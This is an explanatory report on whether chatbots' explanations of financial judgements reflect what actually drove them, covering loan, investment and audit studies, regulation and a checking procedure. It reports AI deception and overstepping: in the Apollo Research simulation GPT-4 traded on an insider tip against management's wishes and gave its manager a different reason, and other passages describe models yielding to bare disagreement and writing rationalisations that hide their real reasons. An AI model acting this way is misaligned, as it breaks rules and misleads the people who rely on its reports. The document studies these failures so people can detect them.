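Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions of each kind, and the scores are uncertain. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.65, so the table doesn't establish which model was best. The models are also old. The individual cases are more useful because they show what went wrong. One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed and was refusing treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They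 nearly always mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect.

A chatbot can get a good score even if its explanations omit something important. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on a question about a rich man and a low-income man, although its explanations hardly ever mentioned the men's wealth, which strongly affected its answers. A loan chatbot could likewise get a respectable overall score even if its explanations consistently left out one improper influence.

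Changing one fact at a time can produce impossible cases. When Mayne and colleagues did this with their own data, they got an executive paid less than $3,000 a month and a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later, so they preferred existing records. But facts often occur together in real records. If large companies usually have low debt, a chatbot influenced only by size could say that it relies on debt, and its explanation would still predict many of its answers. To expose that mistake, a tester needs cases where size and debt don't go together.

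### When two reasons are each enough

Editing a single fact can make a true explanation look false. Suppose the loan file also shows that the company has missed two repayments, and the chatbot says it refused the loan because of both the departing customer and the missed repayments. Assume each fact is four times as common among companies that default, and that neither makes the other more likely. If the risk of default starts at 5%, Bayes' rule gives these results.

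| Facts in the file | Risk of default | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5% | Approve |
| Customer leaving | 17% | Refuse |
| Missed repayments | 17% | Refuse |
| Both | 46% | Refuse |

If a tester removes either fact from the full file, the chatbot still refuses. A tester who looked only at the recommendation would conclude that neither fact mattered, although both are true reasons. The risk estimate is more informative, because it falls from 46% to 17%.

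If the chatbot gives no figure, the tester has to remove both facts and then restore them one at a time. The number of versions to test grows quickly with the number of facts. Ten facts that can each be present or absent give 1,024 versions of the file, and 20 runs of each would require 20,480 replies. Mayne and colleagues used pairs of records that could differ in two facts, so the pairs could catch some of these cases, but only when the second record happened to lack both reasons.

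### Shapley values in bankruptcy and loan data

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide an outcome among several causes. The method adds the facts one at a time in every possible order, records how much each changes the result, and averages each fact's changes. In the loan example, learning about the customer first raises the risk from 5% to 17%, or 12 points. Learning about the customer after the missed repayments raises it from 17% to 46%, or 29 points. The customer's average is therefore 20.5 points. The missed repayments also receive 20.5, so the two facts together account for the full rise of 41 points.

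The method also works on the recommendation alone. Whichever fact comes first changes the recommendation from approval to refusal, and the second changes nothing, so each gets half the credit. Editing one fact at a time in the full file would have given neither fact any credit.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared Shapley values with models' accounts of how each feature affected their answers. Four small open-weight models estimated the probability that companies would go bankrupt, borrowers would repay their loans and finance workers' licences would lapse. The researchers estimated Shapley values for 250 cases in each dataset using SHAP, a method that tries a sample of the possible orders. They then asked the models whether each feature, such as a financial ratio, would have a positive, neutral or negative impact on the classification.

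For each feature, they checked whether higher values tended to raise or lower the model's estimates, then compared that direction with the model's account. The table shows how often the two agreed when the prompt also asked for a short explanation. Random guessing would produce agreement 33% of the time.

| Model | Bankruptcy, 20 features | Loan repayment, 12 features | Average including licences |
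|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 65% | 67% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30% | 58% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 58% | 37% |

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that models without examples or training for the task cannot identify a feature's effect on their classifications. The agreement is too low to rely on, but the test may have been unfair. The models described features in general, not the reasons for a particular decision. They may also have answered about the world instead of their own behaviour. "Positive" was ambiguous, since a high cash balance is good for a company but should lower its predicted risk of bankruptcy. With only 12 loan features, one more agreement changes the result by 8 percentage points.

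The results show that a model can write a fluent general account of how debt or profit affects credit risk, yet get the direction of the effect on its own answers wrong. They don't show how well a current chatbot can explain a single loan refusal, and they don't contradict the better reports from models trained on the choices they had to describe.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats self-explanations as unverified claims to check against Shapley values, and it treats any disagreement as a warning against deployment. Shapley values also need checking, because when SHAP leaves a fact out it has to substitute another value, and the result may describe a company that could never exist.

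### Which client facts drive investment advice

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, measured what influences models' investment allocations by inventing 1,000 clients with different ages, incomes, savings, debts, goals and other characteristics. They kept the main financial facts almost uncorrelated. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 divided each client's money among 20 investment products and gave reasons.

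Ross and Lo then fitted simple statistical models that predicted the allocations from the client facts. For GPT-4o, these accounted for more than 80% of the variation in the amounts allocated to shares, cash and tax-advantaged accounts. Ross and Lo could therefore use the statistical models to estimate how much weight each fact had. The table shows the share of that weight for the client's own description of their risk tolerance, when the language model had no web search.

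| Model | Shares | Bonds and similar products | Cash and savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | under 30% |

Risk tolerance mattered most in nearly every case, while income had little influence. For GPT-5.4's allocations to cash, the client's liquid assets (money available quickly) mattered more than risk tolerance. For tax-advantaged accounts, all four models relied mainly on whether the client was saving for education. Ross and Lo call this reliance on a few facts "heuristic collapse". Web search reduced it in some cases, such as GPT-4o's allocations to cash, but increased it in others.

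Relying heavily on one fact can be reasonable. The products included a savings plan for college costs, so a goal of paying for education should affect whether a client gets one. Risk tolerance is also relevant to buying shares. But Ross and Lo point out that suitable advice must be based on how much risk clients can afford as well as how much they say they want. Someone who needs the money in three years may be unable to recover from a fall in share prices, however willing they are to take risks.

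The study doesn't establish whether the stated reasons matched these influences. The prompt called for an explanation of how the client's profile had driven the allocation, and two other language models judged the explanations. But the judges only compared explanations written with web search to those written without it, using qualities such as depth and relevance to the client. An explanation that carefully discussed age and income could do well even if neither had affected the portfolio.

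An adviser could test a model's explanation with counterfactual edits. If the model says it limited a client's shares because she is 70, the adviser can change her age to 40, adjust related facts such as retirement, and see whether the model allocates more to shares. This would test the reason given to her, but one client can't establish a general pattern.

### Variation between runs and the effects of testing

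If a chatbot refuses the same file in 80% of runs, even someone who knows its tendencies perfectly can predict a single answer correctly only 80% of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated how much this limits their scores by collecting many answers from two models. A predictor who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Random variation therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the remaining prediction errors.

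Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. They mainly discuss tests that delete or alter parts of the input, and don't discuss simulatability separately. A careful prediction test can address several of their objections. Repeated runs reveal random variation, an irrelevant edit such as the change of town shows whether the answer is sensitive to wording, and changing facts together allows for reasons that work in combination.

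They also warn that artificial edits may provoke unusual behaviour. Using existing records avoids some strange edits, but the model may recognise the records. Gemini 3 Pro identified the questions as coming from a well-known diabetes dataset in four of the more than 145,000 explanations that Mayne and colleagues collected. A lender could reduce this risk by using its own unpublished files.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer. A chatbot that refuses a loan when it has to give reasons might approve it when asked only for a decision. A loan officer can check this by running the same application 20 times with a request for reasons and 20 times without. If the refusal rates differ, predictions based on the chatbot's explanations may not apply to decisions it makes without explaining them.

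## What goes wrong when financial work relies on the explanation

If the credit officer believes that customer concentration influenced the chatbot's assessment from the start, she may copy the chatbot's explanation into the credit file, repeat it to her manager and include a version in the refusal letter. The manager will use it to decide how much to trust the chatbot with the next application, and the company will use it to decide what to change before reapplying.

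Most of the evidence on what happens when financial work relies on a chatbot's explanation comes from experiments, trial portfolios and tests on written rules. It shows how a misleading explanation could cost a lender or investor money, but it doesn't document actual losses.

### Whether an explanation makes people follow advice

Researchers often measure reliance by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice and letting them revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

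weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the officer first put the risk at 10%, read the chatbot's estimate of 5% and settled on 6%, she moved four of the five percentage points towards the chatbot's estimate, which means she gave it a weight of 0.8.

Rebholz (2024), in *Conversational User Interfaces*, had 472 students estimate ten quantities, such as how many football pitches it would take to hold everybody in Germany. The students then saw answers that ChatGPT had generated beforehand. They gave an answer more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could press a button to request one. Whether the explanation appeared automatically or on request made no detectable difference. Rebholz warns that a chatbot's explanation can be completely unrelated to how it reached its answer, so the extra weight may be undeserved.

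Other experiments found no such effect. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, gave advice from a GPT model to 118 students answering academic questions. Neither a written justification nor the correctness of the advice significantly changed how much weight they gave it. In *Justification optional*, 1,269 participants accepted a chatbot's advice on moral dilemmas no more readily when it came with reasons. The officer might therefore adopt the 5% simply because the chatbot offered it, and hardly read the explanation.

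*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer effect when the advice was wrong. The 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it written by GPT-3. The table shows the effect on ratings of news headlines when the verdict was wrong.

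| | False headline, called true | True headline, called false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a false explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Adding an explanation made a wrong verdict over 40% more effective in both cases. False explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not registered this comparison in advance. Participants who were already roughly right had less room to move towards the truth than away from it, which could explain some of the difference.

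Participants were less likely to believe a false headline if the explanation didn't logically support the verdict. This flaw reduced belief by 0.35 points, about as much as explanations had added to it. Participants had no significant protection of this kind with true headlines. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were more likely to believe it after reading a false explanation, so the officer's confidence in her own expertise may not protect her.

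The explanations in that experiment made false claims about the world, which a participant could in principle have checked. The loan explanation may be harder to catch, because every fact in it could be correct even if the chatbot copied its 5% from the old memo and then cited the company's steady cash flow.

Explanations can also help people notice mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When people saw only an AI system's answer, they got 48.5% of the questions right and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong answers. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 72.5% and 47.5%. Unlike a loan file, an LSAT question usually contains everything needed to check an argument.

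*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce their reliance on the wrong ones. An explanation seems most useful when errors in the answer show up as visible flaws in the explanation. A post-hoc rationalisation may have no such flaws, because the model wrote it to fit the answer.

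Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested how a chatbot influenced people's choice between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive had significantly less effect. Participants were responding to a whole sales conversation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, but it shows that a chatbot can talk people into a plainly inferior investment.

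### Experiments with loan decisions

An explanation can make people worse at judging a loan decision even if it is faithful. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asked 8,860 adults to judge five decisions by a simple credit algorithm. Two decisions were right, and the other three were mistaken refusals. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

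- a list of all the data available to the algorithm
- the facts that the algorithm used, with their importance
- a combination of the two
- the same combination with the exact rule that the algorithm had followed

The second column of the table gives results for people who saw only the list of data. The other columns show the difference from that group in percentage points.

| | List of data | Facts used | Combination | Combination with rule |
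|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Noticed that the data was wrong | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Noticed too much reliance on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Noticed that a relevant fact had no influence | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident of challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

In the case with the ignored fact, the algorithm refused somebody who earned £280,000 a year because it never considered income. Participants who could see how it worked were less likely to object, yet felt more confident. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have hidden the error, or that participants may have checked whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible.

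The participants were members of the public reading tables, and the researchers warn that the results may be specific to their study design. Even so, the officer shouldn't assume that a faithful explanation will reveal a bad decision. If the chatbot truthfully reported that it had looked only at debt, she might confirm that the debt was low and never ask about the customers.

Conversation makes a chatbot's explanations more persuasive. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) describes a loan-approval experiment with 306 participants, comparing an assistant based on a language model with a fixed dashboard and a simpler, rule-based assistant. The language model's natural explanations increased engagement and trust, but people also trusted the system when its predictions were wrong.

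Professional loan evaluators have done better with a different kind of explanation. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the factors an algorithm had highlighted and others could not. Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing these factors did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their disagreements more accurate. They corrected more mistaken refusals without approving significantly more bad loans. The improvement came mainly from cases where the highlighted factors seemed inconsistent with one another. Disagreeing too often, however, made decisions worse.

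Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, also found a benefit at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators' decisions improved significantly when they had both a large amount of information and machine-generated explanations. The algorithms in these experiments were not chatbots. If the factors an algorithm highlights contradict one another, evaluators have a warning about that algorithm. A chatbot presents its reasons in continuous prose, which may hide such a contradiction.

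Some people prefer not to see an AI system's reasons. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI system's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the system penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. So even if a bank provides honest explanations, it can't assume its staff will read them.

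Customers who receive advice through a banker have even less chance to check the reasoning behind it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank, whose customers were more likely to follow advice from a banker and an AI system together than from AI alone. The difference was larger for riskier investments. Giving the banker the final say did not make the advice worse, so the customers' extra trust did them no obvious harm in this case. That trust could harm them if a banker passed on a chatbot's reasoning without checking it.

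### Investment cases built on wrong figures

An investment case can be logical and still rest on a figure from the wrong year. Suppose a company earns €2 a share, and its share price has risen from €20 last year to €30 now. A chatbot that divides last year's price by this year's earnings will put the shares at 10 times earnings, when the correct figure is 15. It might then explain that the shares look cheap compared with a competitor's at 13 times earnings. That conclusion follows from the chatbot's figures, but the shares are more expensive than the competitor's by this measure.

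*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) reports this mistake and many others. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, the two researchers, who work at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index on their prospects of beating the market. They sorted the chatbots' mistakes into four classes.

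| Class of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding data | Using the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for Amadeus IT Group |
| Interpreting figures | Adding debt in dollars to a market value in euros |
| Calculating | Giving a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct score was 0.56 |
| Correcting and explaining | Admitting that a company's return on equity was wrong, then continuing to use it |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call the danger a "fluency trap" because coherent text makes wrong numbers easy to miss. A reader can catch some of them with little work. An average of two scores has to lie between them, so 0.3 and 0.6 can't average 0.7, whatever their weights. The researchers found several scores outside the possible range.

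Two of the mistakes concern faithfulness directly. One model wrote out new calculations but repeated the final score from an earlier reply, so the new calculations had not produced the score. Another gave a score of 0.72 but couldn't reproduce the factors or weights behind it. An analyst who checked only whether each step sounded reasonable would have missed the first problem and had no steps to check in the second case.

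The study gives no error rates, because the researchers thought the rates would depend too much on the prompt and the model. They report that the models improved considerably over the ten months, though all four classes of error still occurred in January 2026. Developers have since released newer models.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also tracked trial portfolios that bought the five highest-scoring shares each month and bet against the five lowest. With a simple request for scores, the portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35 percentage points a month, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Detailed instructions about which measures to use raised this to 2.24 points. When a person also reviewed the replies and had the model correct its mistakes, the figure was 3.04 points.

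These results suggest that supervision helps, but ten months is a short period for judging investments. Across all 35 shares, the models correctly predicted whether a share would beat the index 55.4% of the time with simple requests, 57.9% with detailed instructions and 57.1% with human review. Human review didn't improve overall accuracy compared with detailed instructions, and the higher return depended on the few shares at the top and bottom of the list. The firmer conclusion is that someone who simply asked a chatbot which shares to buy, and followed the answer because it came with a good explanation, had no reliable advantage over the index.

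### Files that record the wrong reason

Suppose the bank approves the loan at the 5% copied from the memo, and the officer records "low risk because of steady cash flow". A year later, the bank reviews the loan, finds that cash flow is still steady, and doesn't ask whether the other lender had good grounds for its figure. If a hundred files contain similar memos, the bank may have adopted other lenders' opinions in all of them while recording each one as an independent assessment.

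The recorded reason for a decision can also be wrong if a conventional scoring model makes the decision and a chatbot writes the explanation. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit* (2026) found that when language models had to rank the factors by importance on their own, their rankings generally agreed poorly with those derived from the scoring model.

Better-written explanations won't solve this problem. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026), researchers trained a language model to decide mortgage applications and explain its decisions. Expert underwriters and prospective customers both preferred its explanations to those of a model without that training, for qualities such as clarity, relevance to risk and trust. This is useful if readers need to understand the file, but these preferences measure how plausible the explanations seem,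 not whether they reflect how the model reached its decisions.

An audit file can mislead in the same way. Some models in the audit simulation changed their estimates when a partner merely disagreed. If the file then listed the customers' payment history as the reason for the new estimate, a later reviewer would think the payment history had led to the change.

A model can also hide a reason that was in its context. In a 2023 simulation, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure to improve results and gave it a tip about a coming merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but in many runs it traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. A compliance officer who read only these reports would have seen nothing wrong. The scenario was contrived and the model is now old,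 so the simulation doesn't show how often this would happen at a real firm.

### Refusals that name only one of several reasons

A true reason for refusing a loan can still mislead the applicant about what to fix. Suppose a company is losing a customer and has missed repayments, either of which is enough for a refusal, but the refusal letter mentions only the missed repayments. The company borrows from its owners, catches up on its repayments and applies again. The lender refuses again because the customer is still leaving.

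*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) calls the missing quality "recourse validity". An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the person's request stays the same. The explanation must therefore cite at least one fact from each separate reason for the refusal.

Suppose a lender refuses companies with high debt if they also have weak cash flow or have traded for less than three years. A company refused for both reasons only needs to be told about its debt, because reducing it would remove both reasons. The company in the earlier example needs to be told about both the departing customer and the missed repayments, because they are separate problems.

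Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. None covered lending. The rules determined each decision exactly, so he could calculate every reason for a refusal and check whether changing the facts in an explanation could reverse it. In one case, a family had assets above the $100,000 limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which made them ineligible. Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets, so the family could have reduced them and still been ineligible.

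The table covers refusals chosen because they had more than one reason.

| Models | Explanations that could lead to approval |
|---|---|
| Open-weight, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |
| Open-weight, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Commercial, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |

The commercial models' average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more separate reasons. Asking for every reason improved all 14 open-weight models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

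Checking whether the stated reasons were true did almost nothing to identify the failures. This check scored 0.49 at separating useful explanations from useless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Language models acting as judges had the same difficulty. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.62 when asked whether the reasons were correct, but 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender could therefore verify every sentence in its refusal letters and still lead customers to fix the wrong thing.

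Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, because it counts an explanation as a success if any change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. Arunkumar V had 13 models, mostly small ones, write directly to the person who had made the request, then applied exactly the changes the models proposed. These reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

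He drew his cases evenly from all possible combinations of facts, so the percentages don't measure how often real applicants would get bad advice. Another language model identified the reasons in each explanation, though its judgments matched a human's in 95% of a sample of 200. The loan chatbot has no written rule for working out all the reasons for a refusal, so the officer would have to look for them by editing the file.

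### What the rules require

US law on credit refusals comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* notes that lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse consumer credit. This rule is part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation also covers business loans, although larger businesses may have to ask for the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation requires lenders to describe accurately the factors they actually considered or scored, and to include every principal reason. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

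If missed repayments caused the refusal but the letter gives customer concentration as the reason, the letter breaks this rule, even if any banker would find it convincing. So does a letter that gives only one of two principal reasons. But the rule doesn't require the lender to say what changes would be enough for approval, so a lawful letter could still fail the test of recourse.

According to Arunkumar V, European data-protection law requires meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. Rebholz suggests that chatbots could help firms comply, because customers can ask a chatbot about its reasoning, but warns against mistaking the replies for reliable explanations. A firm that simply forwarded a chatbot's self-explanation might be telling the customer about logic the chatbot did not follow.

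The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, including automatic logs and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027. They concern individuals, so they wouldn't cover the officer's assessment of a company. Where they do apply, a log could record the system's inputs and outputs without showing whether the explanation gave the real reason.

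Belton and colleagues reported in February 2025 that the rules of Britain's FCA did not directly address the explainability of AI systems. The Consumer Duty, a general set of rules on the treatment of retail customers, requires firms to give customers the information they need to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions and, where appropriate, to test whether their communications achieve this. A firm would therefore need to consider whether customers can use an explanation as well as whether it is true.

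The British auditing standard on documentation, ISA (UK) 230, requires the audit file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the work, the evidence and the significant judgements. An auditor reading the file would notice an estimate with no supporting evidence, but would be less likely to notice one that a model had increased to satisfy the partner and then justified with documents already in the file.

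## Checking and recording a chatbot's financial judgement, step by step

The file shows a reviewer what evidence the team had, but not what influenced the chatbot's estimate. To find out, a credit or audit team can save the chatbot's judgement at each stage and test what changes it. The procedure below combines methods from separate experiments, so it is reasonable but unproven as a safeguard.

1. Save the first judgement and its evidence before adding anything.
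2. Enter new facts separately from opinions.
3. Give the chatbot the full evidence in a fresh conversation.
4. Send a neutral request and an unsupported challenge as controls.
5. Edit the facts that the explanation names, and some that it doesn't.
6. Recalculate the figures outside the model.
7. Record what changed and why.

### Saving the first judgement and separating facts from opinions

Before she mentions the departing customer, the officer should save her first message, every document she supplied and the chatbot's full reply. If that reply contains nothing about customers, nobody can later mistake the chatbot's remark about having worried early on for part of the original assessment. She could also have the chatbot list its evidence before it makes a judgement, and not allow changes to the list afterwards.

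The list of documents matters because some of them may contain other people's conclusions. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, describes a similar problem in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), where an auditor uploads last year's memo as background and its outdated information affects what the AI tool treats as important. The other lender's memo could affect the loan estimate in the same way, so the officer should leave it out at first and add it later as a separate item.

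She should then enter the news as a fact with a source, such as "The company told us on 3 March that a customer providing 40% of its revenue will leave in June." Her view that 5% looks far too low belongs in a different conversation, because if she puts both in one message, she can't tell which of them changed the answer. Leaving the opinion out avoids the problem, though labelling it may also help a little. Zhao and colleagues found that attaching reliability scores to a user's preferences restored some of the lost accuracy in some families of models.

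### Starting again with all the evidence

For the third step, the officer puts the original file and the news into a new conversation, without the 5% or anything she said about it. This removes the pressure to defend an earlier answer or give way to a user's rebuttal, as Kim and Khashabi did in their side-by-side test.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that language models, including the most capable, do worse when they receive information over several messages than all at once. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) advises users to ask the model to summarise everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the summary. But a summary written after an argument could carry over the chatbot's conclusion or the officer's alarm, so for a loan she should paste in the original documents instead.

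If she does this 40 times and the chatbot recommends refusal in 35, the refusal doesn't depend on how the first conversation went. She still needs the controls to find out what changed the answer in that conversation.

### The loan case with 40 conversations per condition

The team opens new conversations with the original file and keeps 120 in which the chatbot first recommends approval. It records how many began with a refusal and excludes them. It then sends one of three messages in each of the 120 conversations, using each message 40 times. The counts in this example are invented.

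| Second message | Approvals that became refusals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Please confirm or revise your recommendation." | 2 of 40 | 5% |
| "5% looks far too low." | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| The news about the customer, in plain words | 32 of 40 | 80% |

The neutral request shows how often the chatbot reverses simply because somebody asks again. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) shows how badly a count can mislead without such a control. The researchers copied four words from a model's answer into one of the passages it had been given, then checked whether it cited that passage. In one version of the test, they chose passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words it was 79% to 90%, which would look like a powerful effect if the first rate were unknown.

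In the loan case, the challenge adds 40% − 5% = 35 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.40 × 0.60/40 + 0.05 × 0.95/40) ≈ 0.085, or 8.5 points.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 52 points. The formula is crude when a count is as low as two, but a method better suited to small counts gives almost the same range, 17 to 51. So the challenge very probably matters, though the team knows only roughly how much. The news adds 75 points, with an interval of about 61 to 89.

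Next, the team reads the explanations for the 16 reversals that followed the challenge. If four mention the challenge, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The neutral request reversed two of 40 approvals, so the team would expect about two of the 16 reversals even without a challenge. If the explanations for those two don't mention the challenge, the rate among the rest is 4 out of 14, or 29%. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty from such a small sample, since four out of 16 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

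### What the team may conclude from the counts

The team may conclude that, with this file, wording and version of the model, a bare objection often turns an approval into a refusal, and that most of the explanations don't mention the objection. It should therefore give little weight to a refusal that follows such an objection, unless the chatbot points to something in the file that the team can check. The team may also conclude that the news is enough to reverse most approvals without any show of alarm.

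It doesn't show which two of the 16 reversals would have happened anyway, or what caused the refusal in the officer's own conversation. Her message combined the news with alarm, and either can reverse an approval. Another 40 conversations using her exact words would show whether the alarm usually adds to the effect of the news, but not whether it did in her conversation.

The team also cannot call the other 12 explanations false, because the challenge may have made the chatbot recheck the file. None of the three messages tests the remark about early worry, so the team still needs the rerun without the customer list.

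The counts also show a fault unrelated to pressure. The news puts the risk at about 17%, so the chatbot should refuse every time, but it kept recommending approval in eight of the 40 conversations.

Repeating a conversation is informative only if the answers can vary. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran financial tasks 16 times per condition with models set to always choose the most likely next word. Two small models produced identical text every time, while GPT-OSS-120B's outputs were identical only 12.5% of the time. The measure counts any change of wording as a difference, so it doesn't show that the larger model changed its decisions. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes one of the two consistent models. If a chatbot always gave identical replies, a team would learn no more from 40 repetitions than from one, and would have to vary something that shouldn't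 matter, such as the order of the documents.

### Editing more than the explanation mentions

The fifth step is to make counterfactual edits, including edits to facts that the explanation leaves out. The usual precautions about consistent files and joint causes apply. Mayne and colleagues give an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year and named occupation as the main reason. The model reversed its prediction for a second record with the same occupation, in which the person was Black instead of white and divorced instead of never married. Its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so a tester who edited only the occupation would have missed the problem. Because both facts changed together, the example doesn't show which one mattered.

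The team can also check whether the explanation changes sensibly after an edit. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that does this when sorting alerts about possible money laundering. A language model must cite numbered evidence and list what supports its recommendation separately from what contradicts it or is missing. The system then makes a small change, such as removing a link to a high-risk business partner. It checks whether the recommendation changes as expected and whether the explanation stops citing the removed item.

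The system scored 0.98 for the validity of its citations, 0.88 for whether the evidence supported its claims and 0.76 for responding properly to the edits. The scales differ, but the scores suggest that a system that cites its evidence almost perfectly may still give explanations that don't track its decisions. Torres and colleagues used only synthetic data, so a bank's real alerts could give different results.

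### Recalculating figures from the right source

Someone should recalculate every important figure from the original documents, using a spreadsheet or other software. Repeating the chatbot's arithmetic using the same inputs would catch very few errors. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 190 wrong answers that AI systems gave to questions about company finances.

| Main cause of the wrong answer | Number |
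|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence | 145 |
| Wrong definition, method or interpretation | 32 |
| Figures that were not comparable | 8 |
| Wrong period | 3 |
| Arithmetic or accounting error | 2 |

In one case, a system looked up the wrong income table for Walmart and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had actually risen by 65.6%. A calculator would not have caught the error, because the arithmetic was correct for the figures the system used. A language model classified the causes of the errors and nobody checked its classification, so the exact numbers for each cause are uncertain, but arithmetic is clearly not the main problem.

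Software can miss similar errors. The system in *FinVeriQA* (2026) rejects any draft containing a number that its own code hasn't calculated. It doesn't check that the number belongs to the right company or that a cited passage supports the sentence. In the loan case, a correctly calculated debt ratio could pass even if it belonged to the borrower's subsidiary.

Guan and colleagues also built a tool that checks the source, period, unit and definition of each figure as well as the calculation. A language model extracts the figures, and fixed rules then accept the answer, reject it or leave it undecided. The researchers tested the tool and a language model acting as a judge on 357 answers, including the 190 wrong ones. The judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers and the tool accepted 21. However, the tool accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, rejected 65 and left 33 undecided, which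 would give staff plenty to review. The comparison favours the tool somewhat, because the judge had less evidence to work with and the researchers had designed the checks after studying the same 190 errors.

Checking a few sentences in a long memo isn't enough. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos from official company documents, then checked 77,272 claims against those documents. Fewer than 2% of each system's claims contradicted the documents, but between 37% and 41% of its memos contained at least one that did, because each memo made many claims. If a memo made 50 claims, each with an independent 1.2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%. If exactly one of the 50 were wrong, a reviewer who checked ten at random would miss it 80% of the time.

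Human reviewers agreed with 188 of 200 contradictions that the automatic check found. The paper leaves blanks where it should report the audit of claims marked as verified, so we don't know how many errors the check missed. A contradiction could also be trivial, so the team should start with the figures that could change the decision, such as the 40% of revenue and the date the customer leaves.

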